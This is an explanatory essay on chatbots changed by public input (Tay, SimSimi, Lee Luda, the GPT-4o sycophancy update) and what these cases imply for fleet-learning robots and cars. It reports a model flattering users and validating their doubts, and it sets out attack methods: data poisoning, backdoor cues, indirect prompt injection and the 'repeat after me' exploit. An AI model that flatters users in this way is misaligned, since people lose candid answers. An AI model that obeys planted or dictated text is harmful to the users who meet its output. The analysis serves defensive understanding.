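# Chatbots corrupted by public interaction, and what they show about robots and vehicles that learn from field experience

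## How deployed systems learn from the people they meet

Some machine-learning systems keep changing after release because their makers continue to train them on data from everyday use. A chatbot company can train on users' conversations with its product, and a company that runs robots or self-driving cars can train on what the machines' cameras and other sensors record in the field. Part of the attraction is cost. Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues (2023) point out in *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots* that collecting and curating fresh human conversations for every update can be prohibitively expensive. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) write in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* that data from real users may also be closer to what those users want than anything researchers design for them.

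The makers of a deployed system do not choose the people it learns from, some of whom are careless or hostile. The best-known case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew within a day of its launch in March 2016, after Twitter users got it to post abuse. Tay has since been the standard warning about machines that learn from the public. Whether the warning applies to a fleet of robots or cars depends on how experience changes the behaviour of each kind of machine.

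A model consists of a great many numbers, called weights, and the code that uses them. Training changes the weights. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of a model that has to complete the sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". Its guesses are largely random at first. Training on millions of sentences then adjusts the weights slightly, again and again, until the model ranks plausible words such as "right" or "around" highest. In a robot or vehicle, the weights encode a policy, the learned rule that maps what the machine senses to what it does. Every copy of a given version has the same weights, so a change to them affects everyone who encounters that version.

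### The loop in six steps

A system that learns from the public goes through the same loop whether it talks or drives:

1. Someone supplies an input.
2. The system records it.
3. People or programs select which recordings to train on.
4. The developer updates the model.
5. The developer releases the new version.
6. The supplier sees the result and can adjust the next input.

When a user types an insult at a chatbot, the company's servers store the conversation. The user has some say in whether it is used for training. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, ChatGPT trains on people's conversations unless they opt out, and even someone who has opted out may submit an entire conversation by clicking thumbs up or thumbs down on one answer. Developers then filter the data. OpenAI removes hate speech and spam from the web text it trains on, and Weeks and colleagues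 describe filters that drop poor-quality replies before a chatbot trains on its own conversations. Such filters may well remove a plainly worded insult before training.

If it does get through, its effect depends on where it sits in the training data. Each training example for a chatbot is a pair: a context *c*, meaning the last few turns of a conversation, and a response *r*. Training adjusts the model *M* so as to raise

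$$\sum_t \log M(r_t \mid c, r_{<t})$$

which is the log-probability that the model gives to the response, one word or piece of a word ($r_t$) at a time, given the context and the words before it. In the method that Weeks and colleagues study, the developer always puts the human's replies in the *r* slot and leaves the bot's out, to avoid reinforcing the bot's existing failures. This is sensible, and it is also the weak point, because the insult now counts as a model answer. The next version becomes a little more likely to say it in a similar conversation.

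The company tests the updated chatbot before releasing it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists automated test sets, hands-on trials by staff, safety evaluations that can block a launch, and a trial with a small number of users. After the release, someone who insulted the chatbot earlier can return, check whether it has learned anything from the insult, and try something else.

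When a driver swings in front of a self-driving car and brakes for no reason, the car's sensors capture the scene, but the recording has to leave the car before anyone can train on it. An upload trigger is a rule that decides which moments of field experience a machine sends back for possible training. Tesla's *Data Provision Disclosure* says the company collects video clips "only in limited scenarios" for what it calls "Fleet Learning", and it names collisions and software failures among the events that make a product generate data. A sudden stop might or might not qualify. Software can help with the choice. Waymo (2026), which runs driverless taxis, describes an AI "critic" that detects undesirable driving both in simulation and on the road.

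If the developer keeps the clip, it trains a new policy on that clip and the rest of its data. The policy then goes through a release test, a check that a new version must pass before it reaches users or machines. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a simulator that both trains and tests the driving software, and Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) mentions twelve acceptance criteria that the company uses before deploying safety-relevant software updates. The cars get the new policy only after it passes. The driver who braked learns almost nothing from this process. To see a result, they would have to meet another car from the same fleet later and guess whether it behaved differently because of them.

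There is another difference between the two cases, and it is easy to miss. The insult enters the training data as an example of what to say. The braking enters as a situation, the *c* of the pair, and what the car learns to do about it comes from somewhere else: a human driver's reaction, perhaps, or trial and error in a simulator. A stranger on the road can therefore choose the scene without directly choosing the lesson. (The exception is any part of the system that learns to predict other road users. For that part, what the stranger did *is* the right answer.)

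### Four routes from public input to behaviour

A chatbot can post something vile in public without having learned it from users. In the crudest case, a user gives the bot an echo command to repeat an insult, and the insult appears under the bot's name. This doesn't change how the bot responds to the next user. Tay seems to have done more than echo text, since eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* describes the account as parroting users and ultimately generating racially charged conversations of its own. A screenshot of an offensive post usually doesn't show whether the bot repeated the text on request or generated it.

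A model's answer also depends on its context, the text it is given when it answers. This includes the conversation so far and any outside text the system fetches, such as recent posts. Fetching this outside text is called retrieval. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, note that retrieval lets an operator modify what a system knows "without the need for retraining". Outsiders can do the same if they can write to the places the system reads from. An attacker can plant instructions in a web page and wait for the system to fetch it, which Vassilev and colleagues call indirect prompt injection. One such page can affect many users while it is up. But the weights have not changed, so the behaviour should stop once the page is gone or the system stops reading it.

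Developers can also turn user feedback, including ratings, corrections and later behaviour, into a training signal. The model then learns from how users respond to text it has written itself. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a ChatGPT model, whose training had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward signal. Although nobody had attacked the model, the new version flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. The company finished the rollout on 25 April and began to reverse it on the 28th. Its early assessment was that several changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check, and that user ratings, which sometimes favour agreeable answers, had probably amplified the shift. The automated tests had generally looked good and trial users had seemed to like the new version, although some expert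 testers had said that it "felt" slightly off.

Someone could also do this on purpose. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) reports laboratory tests on small open models in which a single ordinary user, who could only write prompts and rate the answers, planted false facts or insecure coding habits in a model trained on user feedback. These then turned up in the model's answers to other users. People also reward bad output without planning to corrupt the model. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reproduces a real conversation in which a user praised the model for answers that broke its safety restrictions.

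The remaining route is training on the input itself, as happened with the insult above. The user's words, or the recorded scene, go into the training data, and the developer changes the model's weights to fit them. Ratings also lead to changed weights, but with ratings the outsider contributes a vote rather than the training material. Both routes change the model for everyone, while an echo or a hostile web page leaves it unchanged.

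### Terms for the speed of learning and for attacks on it

Developers can update weights at very different speeds. Online learning means updating a model from each new input while it is in use. Periodic retraining means collecting data, training on it as a batch, and releasing a new version. OpenAI periodically retrained GPT-4o, counting five major updates in the year after its launch in May 2024, or about one every couple of months. Periodic retraining on a chatbot's recent conversations with users is called dialogue-based learning.

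Public statements blur the distinction. Fortune's *How Tesla Autopilot Learns* (2015) reported Elon Musk's claim that Tesla's driver-assistance system was constantly learning from data that the cars collect. Ten years later, Waymo said that its driving software "is constantly learning" in a post about the review that such software must pass before each major advance. A car whose software is reviewed this way may well collect data all day, but its safety-relevant behaviour changes when a new version ships. The accurate term is fleet learning, which means training one shared model on the experience of many deployed robots or vehicles, then sending the update to all of them.

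Experts disagree even about how Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned. Vassilev and colleagues say it was updated in real time, whereas Weeks and colleagues class it as dialogue-based learning, which they define as periodic, and add that limited technical information was released about the incident.

Data poisoning means placing examples in a system's training data to change what it learns. The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that the attacker supplied. Some poisoning aims at general damage, such as making a chatbot rude to everyone. Other poisoning creates a backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears only when a chosen cue is present. The cue can be a phrase or a small patch on an image, and Vassilev and colleagues cite work in which researchers poisoned face-recognition systems using sunglasses and earrings as cues. A backdoor is hard to notice because the model behaves normally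 otherwise. It also requires more of the attacker, who must influence the training data and then present the cue to the system after release.

### When an old case counts as evidence about a new one

Many of the precedents people cite in this area do not fit. An earlier incident is evidence about a new system to the extent that the two share open access to the input, a path from that input to behaviour, and a motive.

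Poisoning a system is difficult without access to its training. Vassilev and colleagues observe that an attacker needs some control over the training process, and that most outsiders have none. Learning from the public gives outsiders some of that control, but how much varies. In Weeks and colleagues' study, the attacker writes one side of some conversations, while in Hillel and colleagues' study, the attacker cannot write any of the training text. Someone on a public road can arrange a scene but has no say in how the company labels it.

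The route matters because each of the four fails in a different way. In a familiar example, a car's vision system mistakes an altered stop sign for a speed-limit sign. Vassilev and colleagues class this as evasion, an attack on a finished model through what it senses. Evasion is a real problem, but the car has learned nothing from the sign, so the example is very weak evidence about whether strangers can corrupt a fleet through its training. Likewise, a chatbot that repeats abuse from posts it has just fetched is evidence about retrieval rather than training.

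Corrupting a system also takes someone who wants to do it enough to make the effort. With chatbots, people need little motivation. Ju and colleagues had crowdworkers judge a sample of what people said to BlenderBot 3, Meta's public chatbot. The crowdworkers rated 31% of the human turns as poor quality and 42% of those as rude or inappropriate, or about 13% of the sample. Not all of these people were trying to teach the bot anything, but being rude to a chatbot has no consequences for the user, and many people evidently enjoy it.

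Gmail's spam filter meets all three conditions. Anyone can send an email, the filter was learning continuously from the mail it received, and spammers profit when their messages arrive. Vassilev and colleagues recount that, at about the time of Tay, attackers sent millions of emails to try to poison the filter. OpenAI's flattering update had the access and the path but no attacker, so it is good evidence that a feedback loop can drift by itself, though only weak evidence about sabotage. Anyone on a public road has access to a fleet of cars, and a path exists wherever the company trains on what the cars record. The motive is harder to judge, but a prankster, a competitor, or a resident who wants the cars to avoid their street might have one.

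Even if all three conditions hold, a fleet differs from Tay in ways that might invalidate the comparison. First, the effects of an attack take longer to appear. Tay was posting abuse within hours, so its users could see what worked, whereas someone who stages a scene for a car has to wait for a new release, and the developer can use that time to notice that something is wrong. Second, attacking a fleet takes more resources. A staged event, meaning a real-world scene or behaviour arranged so that a machine will record it and learn from it, requires a place, some equipment and usually a person willing to be there. The attack that Weeks and colleagues built uses software agents that pose as users and need no human supervision. Third, developers curate a fleet's data, meaning they select, label and filter it before training. Chatbot companies do this too, so the open questions are how much more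 a fleet's curation catches and whether the people and programs sorting the data can tell a staged event from a genuine one.

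## What happened to Tay

Microsoft released Tay on 23 March 2016, on Twitter and the messaging apps Kik and GroupMe. The name stood for "thinking about you", and the bot wrote like a flippant American teenager. People could chat with it or send it photographs. Bass (2016), in *Clippy's Back*, describes sending a selfie and getting it back with her face circled in orange and a caption about holding on to her youth. Microsoft intended Tay to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24, according to *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), the apology that Peter Lee, a corporate vice president at Microsoft Research, published two days after the launch.

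Microsoft also promised that Tay would learn, telling visitors to its website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", so the experience could become more personal (quoted in IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*). The promise is ambiguous. Tay might have stored facts about a user to chat better with that same user. Microsoft might have collected the conversations for later research, and a spokeswoman told a reporter that whatever Tay learned would "inform future products" (in a passage reproduced by the security blogger Davi Ottenheimer in flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me*, 2016). Or Tay's shared model might have changed while it was online, so that one person's messages altered its replies to everyone else. Strangers could have corrupted Tay's learning for other people on the day only if the shared model changed, and the website's promise doesn't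 establish that it did.

Microsoft had prepared for abuse. Lee wrote that the team had built in "a lot of filtering", run user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested the bot under various conditions. Tay's replies drew on public data, which Microsoft said it had cleaned and filtered, and on input from improvisational comedians. Some topics had fixed rules, including one against trolling about Gamergate, an online harassment campaign aimed at women in the video-game industry. Lili Cheng, who ran the lab that developed Tay, still told Bass before the launch that "Tay is going to offend somebody."

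### Sixteen hours on Twitter

Tay's first run lasted about sixteen hours. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) and Quartz's *Microsoft’s AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk* both report that it signed off just after midnight on Thursday. The Verge gives the times of its own updates in Eastern Time, so this was probably midnight in New York and 9 p.m. at Microsoft's headquarters near Seattle. Tay would then have launched at about 8 a.m. Eastern. In those sixteen hours it gained over 50,000 Twitter followers and posted over 96,000 tweets, according to MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016). That is roughly a hundred tweets a minute, too many for staff to read before they went out.

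Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student in computational social science, gives the most detailed chronology on his blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016). He compiled it from Twitter and from /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan whose users enjoy provoking people. The first /pol/ thread about Tay began at 11:00. For several hours users pestered the bot more or less at random, and Thomas saw no sign that this had corrupted it. At about 16:50 a Twitter user discovered by chance that anyone who told Tay "repeat after me" could make it post whatever they sent next. At 16:55 someone posted instructions on /pol/, with a demonstration.

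Thomas doesn't give a time zone for these events, and it makes a difference of three hours. Taking 8 a.m. Eastern as the launch:

| Event | Hours after launch if his times are Eastern | Hours after launch if they are Pacific |
|---|---|---|
| First /pol/ thread (11:00) | 3 | 6 |
| Discovery of the command (about 16:50) | almost 9 | almost 12 |
| Instructions on /pol/ (16:55) | about 9 | about 12 |
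| Sign-off | 16 | 16 |

A 2019 IEEE Spectrum retrospective, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, places a 4chan post urging users to flood Tay with abuse "just a few hours" after the release. This fits Eastern Time better, but it's hardly conclusive. The retrospective also confirms that trolls exploited the command, but neither it nor the other reports from the time say when they discovered it. The times of 16:50 and 16:55 therefore rest on one blogger's reading of the posts. Either way, more than half of Tay's time online had passed before the command became widely known.

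On 23 March, a user asked Tay whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, and it replied with a garbled sentence linking him to Hitler. The Next Web (2016) treats this reply as the turn for the worse, whereas Thomas puts the turn at the discovery of the command. These accounts also omit the hour of the reply. If it came before 16:50, text that trolls inserted through the command can't have caused it, unless somebody had found the command earlier.

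The offensive posts included support for Nazis, sexual comments, and insults aimed at women and Black people, according to the AFP news agency's *Microsoft grounds foul-mouthed teen-speak bot* (2016). Microsoft began deleting them on Thursday morning, but screenshots survived.

### Microsoft's explanation, and an accidental return

Microsoft changed its explanation within two days. The company called Tay a machine-learning project in a statement that The Verge added to its story on Thursday morning, and said that "as it learns" some of its responses were inappropriate and reflected the way people were talking to it. That day, a spokesperson also emailed eWeek a statement in which Microsoft blamed a coordinated effort to abuse Tay's "commenting skills". The German broadcaster DW quotes much the same wording. In Friday's apology, Lee wrote that a coordinated attack by some users had "exploited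 a vulnerability in Tay". He said the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made a critical oversight for this attack.

Lee never described the vulnerability. A report on the apology carried by TechYes noted the omission and said that people generally suspected the "repeat after me" command, as did the blogger Neville Hobson. Lee's wording gives this some support, since he wrote of a specific vulnerability that his team was already working to address, which sounds more like a feature than a general tendency to pick up users' language. This is weak evidence, though, because a company in this position has an obvious reason to say that it was attacked rather than that its product learned the behavior from the public.

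Microsoft drew broad lessons, which would be reasonable whether Tay had learned the abuse or only repeated it. Lee argued that AI systems feed off both positive and negative interactions, that the challenge was as much social as technical, and that a company can't predict every misuse without making some mistakes in public. Cheng told Bass that the team had probably focused too much on the technical side.

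On 30 March Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online during testing. Tay posted about smoking drugs in front of the police, then began repeating a stock message several times a second, telling people that they were too fast and should rest. The Guardian called this a meltdown, in a summary that the AI Incident Database's *Incident 6* reproduces. Because the repeated posts mentioned Tay's own username, they filled the feeds of its more than 200,000 followers. Microsoft took Tay offline again.

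The runaway message looks like a fault in how the software handled replies, and the drug jokes could have come from almost any collection of teenage chatter, so the episode is weak evidence about learning. It came at a bad time for Microsoft, which had chosen the same day to present chatbots to software developers as its next big idea. The company still planned to rerelease Tay once it could make the bot safe, Bass reported, but in December it launched a successor, Zo, instead.

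### Did Tay learn the abuse or repeat it?

Ottenheimer makes the strongest claim that Tay's offensive tweets came from users telling it to repeat their words. In his account, a user told Tay to repeat after them, Tay agreed, the user sent something offensive, and Tay posted it under its own name. The user then took a screenshot of only the last step, so that Tay seemed to have volunteered the remark. Ottenheimer says he analysed tens of thousands of tweets and found that dictation was "almost always" the cause. He calls the command a backdoor, by which he means a feature that Microsoft had left unlocked, not a learned behaviour. However, the sample he published was small and, as he acknowledges, non-random. His claim at one point that every objectionable statement began with the command is too strong.

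The Verge's search of Tay's tweets supports a more moderate version. Many of the nastiest were copies of what users had told Tay to say, although The Verge didn't count them. Others were not copies, including the Gervais reply, which came in the middle of an unremarkable conversation. Within fifteen hours, Tay also praised and insulted both feminism and a transgender celebrity. The Verge took such remarks as a sign that some of the abuse was "sinking in". Walker (2016), in *The Internet Turns a Chatbot Into a Nazi*, likewise treated the command as only part of the problem.

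In the first version of his post, Thomas argued that Tay learned from dictated text. He thought the text entered Tay's language system, where Tay could reuse and remix it in later conversations, and that further abuse then reinforced it. He withdrew this claim in an update at 5:25 p.m. Pacific time. He had searched for dictated text that reappeared later and found none. As far as he could see, Tay repeated such text only immediately after the command. His search is fairly good evidence against the claim, because he was trying to support it. But tweets were disappearing while he searched, and he acknowledges that he had no access to Tay's code or test results.

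Later that evening Thomas found the Gervais exchange in Google's cache, with no command before it. He accepted that Tay had generated the reply but didn't think trolls had taught Tay to say it. He thought it looked like a typical machine-made sentence, based on a large body of text in which Hitler, totalitarianism and atheism often occur together. He suggested that Tay might have produced a harmless sentence with the same structure if someone had asked whether Gervais was a Christian.

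The material in an unprompted offensive remark may have been in the system before launch, though people often treat such remarks as proof that a chatbot learned from its users. The number of tweets Tay sent makes this more plausible. If one in a thousand had gone wrong for reasons unrelated to trolls, that would have produced nearly a hundred bad tweets, and people were looking for them. Tay's contradictory remarks about feminism also fit this explanation, because a campaign that had shifted the whole model should have pushed its replies mostly in one direction. It's hard to be sure without the time of each tweet.

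In a later post, which Ottenheimer quotes, Thomas argued that Tay used ALICE, an open-source library of fixed rules for chatbots, or something similar, and that the command came from an old rule Microsoft had failed to remove. If so, Tay could obey "repeat after me" without learning anything. The theory is plausible, but Microsoft has never confirmed it, and a matching rule in a public library doesn't prove that Tay used that library.

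The opposing view, that Tay is a real case of data poisoning, has more official backing. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, includes the case in ATLAS, its public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and PromptRiskDB's *Tay Poisoning* reproduces the record. According to that record, Tay used its Twitter conversations as training data. Attackers coordinated to exploit this, using the "repeat after me" command to skew the dataset towards racist and offensive language. Tay's algorithms then began to generate such language themselves, and Tay repeated it unprompted to innocent users. On this account, repetition and learning were two stages of the same attack.

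The public evidence for this sequence is thin. The case goes back to the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a framework that Microsoft and MITRE released with other organisations in 2020. In *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020), Microsoft said that it and MITRE had vetted the framework's attacks as effective against real systems. Their assessment deserves some weight, since Microsoft presumably had Tay's logs. But the framework's *Case Studies Page* cites only Lee's apology and the IEEE Spectrum retrospective for its claim that attackers had poisoned Tay's training data. An earlier draft of the page makes the same claim and cites only the apology, which doesn't mention training data. The later version names Microsoft as the reporter of two tests on the company's own systems but names no reporter for Tay.

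To show that Tay learned from its attackers, someone would have to trace a phrase or opinion from their messages to later replies to users who hadn't asked for it, and show that Tay wasn't already producing it on the first morning. Even then, the effect might be limited to users who had themselves been abusive, if Tay was only adapting to each person. The Gervais exchange is a poor test of this because Ottenheimer regards the user as an attacker, while The Verge saw nothing unusual in the conversation. If Weeks and colleagues are right that Tay learned through periodic retraining, Microsoft would have had to retrain and release it again within sixteen hours for the abuse to have changed its weights.

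Users probably dictated most of the worst posts, and Tay's pre-launch data or the way it assembled sentences probably produced at least some of the rest. Tay may also have learned from its attackers during the day, but nobody has shown this publicly. The ATLAS record may draw on evidence it doesn't cite.

### How Tay became a standard case of poisoning

Researchers have mostly treated the cause of Tay's behaviour as settled. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of attacks on machine learning, cites Tay as proof that poisoning is more than an academic exercise, and blames a design that mimicked people without recognising when they were misleading it. *Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning* (2020) describes a coordinated effort that exploited a feedback loop. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022) says that Tay was meant to learn language from its users and "instead learned offensive statements".

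The diagnosis has hardly changed since. *Decoding the Black Box* (2025) attributes Tay's vulnerability to its learning algorithm, and *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) uses Tay as its example of purposeful poisoning. In July 2026 the Israeli research institute INSS (2026) put Tay first among the real-world cases in a memorandum on poisoning.

These works don't offer new evidence about Tay. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* relies on a Guardian news story, and *Large Language Models as Search Engines* on a New York Times report that Thomas had mocked at the time as a summary of other newspapers. One of those newspapers, Business Insider, had written that only some of the offensive posts came from the command, a qualification that the later papers leave out. *Chatbot Deployment Considerations for Application-Agnostic Human-Machine Dialogues* (2025) says of the command that Tay would repeat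 a phrase and also "learn" it, adding it to its vocabulary. This is very close to the claim that Thomas had withdrawn nine years earlier. The papers mostly rely on the same few days of news coverage, so a reader who finds the same diagnosis in half a dozen of them might well assume, wrongly, that several groups had investigated.

The AI Incident Database is less specific, classing the incident under all three of its headings for what can go wrong: a mismatch with the designers' intentions, a failure to cope with the inputs, and a lack of monitoring or control. Each classification is defensible, and each could apply even if Tay had learned nothing from its attackers.

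### XiaoIce, the chatbot that Microsoft had already released

Microsoft had some reason to expect Tay to go well. It had released XiaoIce, a social chatbot for Chinese users, in May 2014, according to *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018). In his apology, Lee said that XiaoIce had some 40 million users and that its success had led Microsoft to wonder whether a similar bot would appeal to people in a "radically different cultural environment". Zhou, Li and Gao (2018), in *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*, later claimed over 660 million active users since the release, with an average of 23 conversational turns per session. All three worked at Microsoft, so these are the company's own figures.

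Exposure to the public does not seem to be enough on its own to ruin a chatbot. By March 2016, XiaoIce had been talking to people for almost two years, and Lee mentions no comparable failure. User behaviour also influenced XiaoIce, since Zhou and colleagues say they optimised it for long-term engagement, measured by the expected number of turns in a session.

It's less clear what protected XiaoIce. It may have had better filters, no command for dictating posts, or a slower way of learning. Its users also seem to have wanted something different. Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* quotes a New York Times report that people often turned to XiaoIce when they had a broken heart or had lost a job, and often told it that they loved it. People who confide in a chatbot have little reason to sabotage it. Tay's attackers had an audience, because Tay replied publicly on Twitter under the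 name of a Microsoft product, and a striking screenshot could reach thousands of people.

We can't tell from this comparison whether Tay learned the abuse, because the two bots differed in too many ways. But it does suggest that the number of users is a poor measure of how well a company has tested a system against hostile users. A dangerous command could go unnoticed through millions of friendly conversations, and through user studies if the participants were trying to use the bot as intended.

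### What each diagnosis would teach

If Tay only repeated what people dictated, Microsoft made an ordinary software mistake. Developers should look for every feature that lets a user choose a bot's exact words, then remove it or filter its output like everything else the bot says. They can do this before launch, and if they miss a feature, they can switch it off within hours. The attack doesn't change the model, so there is nothing in it to undo. For robots and cars, the closest equivalent is a stranger who can send the machine a direct command. This is a serious security problem, but slower retraining and better curation would not help.

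If Tay's offensive text came from data that Microsoft had gathered before the launch, its users would have exposed an existing fault, and the remedy is to filter that data more carefully and test the bot on awkward questions. Similarly, a car in a fleet might drive badly in some situation because of its original training data, and a prankster might happen to catch it on video.

If Tay learned from its attackers, the problem is harder, because Microsoft had advertised learning from users as part of the product. The developer then has to limit how much any group of users can contribute, inspect the data before training on it, and keep an older version to return to. The important question is then how much hostile conversation it takes to change a chatbot. Nobody outside Microsoft knows what Tay trained on or when, so experiments that deliberately retrain chatbots on hostile conversations are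 a much better source of evidence.

In the ATLAS account, text that users dictated to Tay became training data. If a developer later trains on a bot's posts, a user who can dictate those posts also chooses what the bot learns to say, because the abuse is already labelled as something the bot said. Developers could prevent this by marking text the bot was told to repeat and keeping it out of the training data. Most strangers on a road have no comparable power over a car, but customers have some if the company trains its cars to imitate their driving.

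## Later chatbots changed by public input

As far as anyone has shown, Tay repeated dictated text only when replying to the person who had dictated it. SimSimi, a chat app that many schoolchildren used, passed one user's words on to other users by design. Webwise, an Irish internet-safety service, explained that the app's "Teach" function let a user enter any phrase and any reply, which the app might then give to somebody else who typed the phrase. A bully could therefore enter another pupil's name and an abusive reply. The BBC's *Anti-bullying campaigners call for a ban on chatbot app SimSimi* describes children who typed in their own names and got abuse from anonymous authors.

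SimSimi's developer wrote in the Windows app store that the app's remarks were "totally taught by users and not intended by the developer", according to The City's *The digital playground bully* (2017), and it admitted that some abusers were making the app say nasty things. It offered a switch for turning off bad words and a way to flag replies as cyberbullying. A word filter can't do much about a cruel rumour in polite language, and flagging helps only after somebody has read the reply.

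Schools in Ireland wrote to parents, and The Irish Times' *SimSimi app linked to bullying suspends access to Irish users* reports that students, parents and education authorities criticised SimSimi. The developer suspended the service in Ireland on 29 March 2017. People could still download the app, but it answered every message with "I do not talk in Ireland for a while", according to TheJournal.ie's *Controversial 'bullying' app SimSimi goes offline in Ireland*.

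None of these descriptions involves changing a model's weights. SimSimi seems to have stored taught replies and repeated them to other users who typed the matching phrase. One person could corrupt it. A common greeting may have had thousands of taught replies, so one nasty reply would rarely have come up. But hardly anyone except a classmate would teach the app a reply to a particular pupil's name, so the bully's reply may have been the only one. That pupil could see nothing but abuse when typing their own name, even if abusive entries were a tiny share of the whole store. This is similar to a backdoor with the victim's name as the cue, except that the victim supplies the cue unknowingly.

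### Whose words Lee Luda used

Lee Luda (also spelled Iruda), a South Korean chatbot, also answered with stored text, but the public couldn't add to the store. Scatter Lab, a start-up in Seoul, released Luda on Facebook Messenger in December 2020 with the persona of a 20-year-old woman. It had more than 750,000 users within a month. Luda made hateful remarks about minorities, calling lesbians disgusting in one reply, and some men got it to talk about sex. The company suspended the service on 11 January 2021, about 20 days after launch.

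Many people saw this as a repeat of Tay. DW's *'Deepfakes' rattle South Korea's tech culture* says users effectively hijacked Luda. A subheading in The Korea Herald's *CEO says controversial AI chatbot ‘Luda’ will socialize in time* (2021) says Luda was "taught hate speech". But in the same article, Scatter Lab's chief executive, Kim Jong-yoon, rejected the comparison with Tay. He said Luda would not immediately apply users' conversations to its learning system, and the company would introduce learning signals gradually so that the bot could distinguish acceptable remarks from unacceptable ones.

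Kim was defending his product, so the findings of South Korea's privacy regulator are better evidence than his word. Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea* summarises those findings. Scatter Lab ran two other apps, one of which analysed how affectionate couples were in their private messages on KakaoTalk, a popular messaging service. The company trained Luda's model on about 9.4 billion of these messages from 600,000 people. It then put 100 million messages from women in their twenties into a database and programmed Luda to answer by selecting one of them.

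With this design, a user's message could influence which reply Luda selected but couldn't make it produce a new sentence. If the regulator's description is complete, a real woman had probably written the remark about lesbians in a private chat, long before any troll messaged Luda. According to Buaeri's *AI 'Iruda' Service Temporarily Suspended*, Scatter Lab's apology referred to discriminatory terms that came to light during beta testing, so at least some of the problem existed before the public launch.

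Abusive users still played a part. On several online message boards, they posted methods for getting sexual conversations out of Luda, with screenshots, much as 4chan users had shared the "repeat after me" command. A hundred million private messages between young people and their friends or partners would contain a suitable reply to almost any provocation, and the posts helped others find one. But unless Scatter Lab was training on the new conversations, what a user drew out of Luda stayed in that user's chat, and other people saw it only as a screenshot.

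The company intended to train on hostile conversations later, and Kim said he expected the first results within the first quarter of 2021. Luda went offline only days after he said this, before the attackers' conversations could change it for everyone.

People outside the company disagreed about who was to blame. Jeon Chang-bae, who chaired a Korean association for AI ethics, told The Korea Times (2021) that the firm was fundamentally responsible for launching an ill-prepared service, though he also wanted schools to teach young people better behaviour. The evidence favours blaming the company's data for the hate speech. Blame for the sexual conversations is more mixed, because users sought them out and Scatter Lab had expected this. Asia Economy reports that the company introduced penalties for abusive users and a model that detects abuse for Luda's second version. These measures deal with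 the users but would not remove a hateful message from the store.

The damage was harder to undo than with SimSimi, whose developer could presumably delete a bad reply. Scatter Lab had trained a model on messages without the explicit consent of the people who wrote them. Four days after the suspension, the company said it would discard both the database and the learning algorithms, according to The Korea Times (2021). In April the regulator fined it 103.3 million won, about $92,900, for eight violations of privacy law. The regulator also found that, from October 2019, Scatter Lab had posted its models and 1,431 of the messages on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, where anyone could download them and keep a copy.

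### Flattery that nobody planned

Public input changed the weights of a widely used chatbot in the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which left ChatGPT flattering its users. The input was ratings from ordinary users, who were presumably just rating their own conversations.

The mechanism is reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training changes the weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. One signal might measure whether an answer is correct, and another whether users like it. OpenAI has not published how it combines them, but a weighted sum is a reasonable simplification:

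$$R(x,y) = \sum_k w_k R_k(x,y)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response, $R_k$ is the score from signal $k$, and $w_k$ is the weight the developer gives that signal. These weights are settings, separate from the weights inside the model.

Suppose a model can respond to a bad business plan with either candour or flattery. In this invented example, the main signal scores the candid answer 2 points higher, while user ratings score the flattering answer 3 points higher. If the main signal counts for 80% and the ratings for 20%, the candid answer comes out ahead by 1.6 to 0.6. If they count equally, the flattering answer does, by 1.5 to 1.0. The model's behaviour can therefore reverse without any change in how users rate its answers. The weakening of the main signal that OpenAI described would have worked this way.

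OpenAI gave two accounts within days, and they differ somewhat. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The second, longer account attributed the problem to several changes, including ones to memory and the freshness of the data. The first account also presents ratings as a normal part of training, whereas the second describes them as an additional signal that came with this update. OpenAI may have used ratings before in some other form. Nobody outside the company can say how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

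The problem came from adding up a great many thumbs-up ratings for kind answers. Each rating was legitimate feedback, so filters against abuse would not have helped. With 500 million people using ChatGPT each week at the time, any one person's ratings probably made almost no difference.

Users' approval influenced both the model's training and the decision to launch it. Before the release, OpenAI ran a trial with a small group of users and measured, among other things, their ratings and which answers they preferred. A model that had learned to please people was likely to do well in this trial, and this one did. OpenAI had no test specifically for flattery, and it gave the trial users' approval more weight than its own testers' unease.

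The episode lasted five or six days. OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday 24 April. By Sunday it was clear something was wrong, and late that night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model reads before each conversation. This quickly reduced the harm without changing any weights. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It later promised to test for flattery before each launch and to block releases over personality problems, even when users seem to like the new version.

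OpenAI fixed the problem quickly because it had a good earlier version to restore. Identifying a good version is harder when a change builds up over several updates.

### Grok and the posts it read

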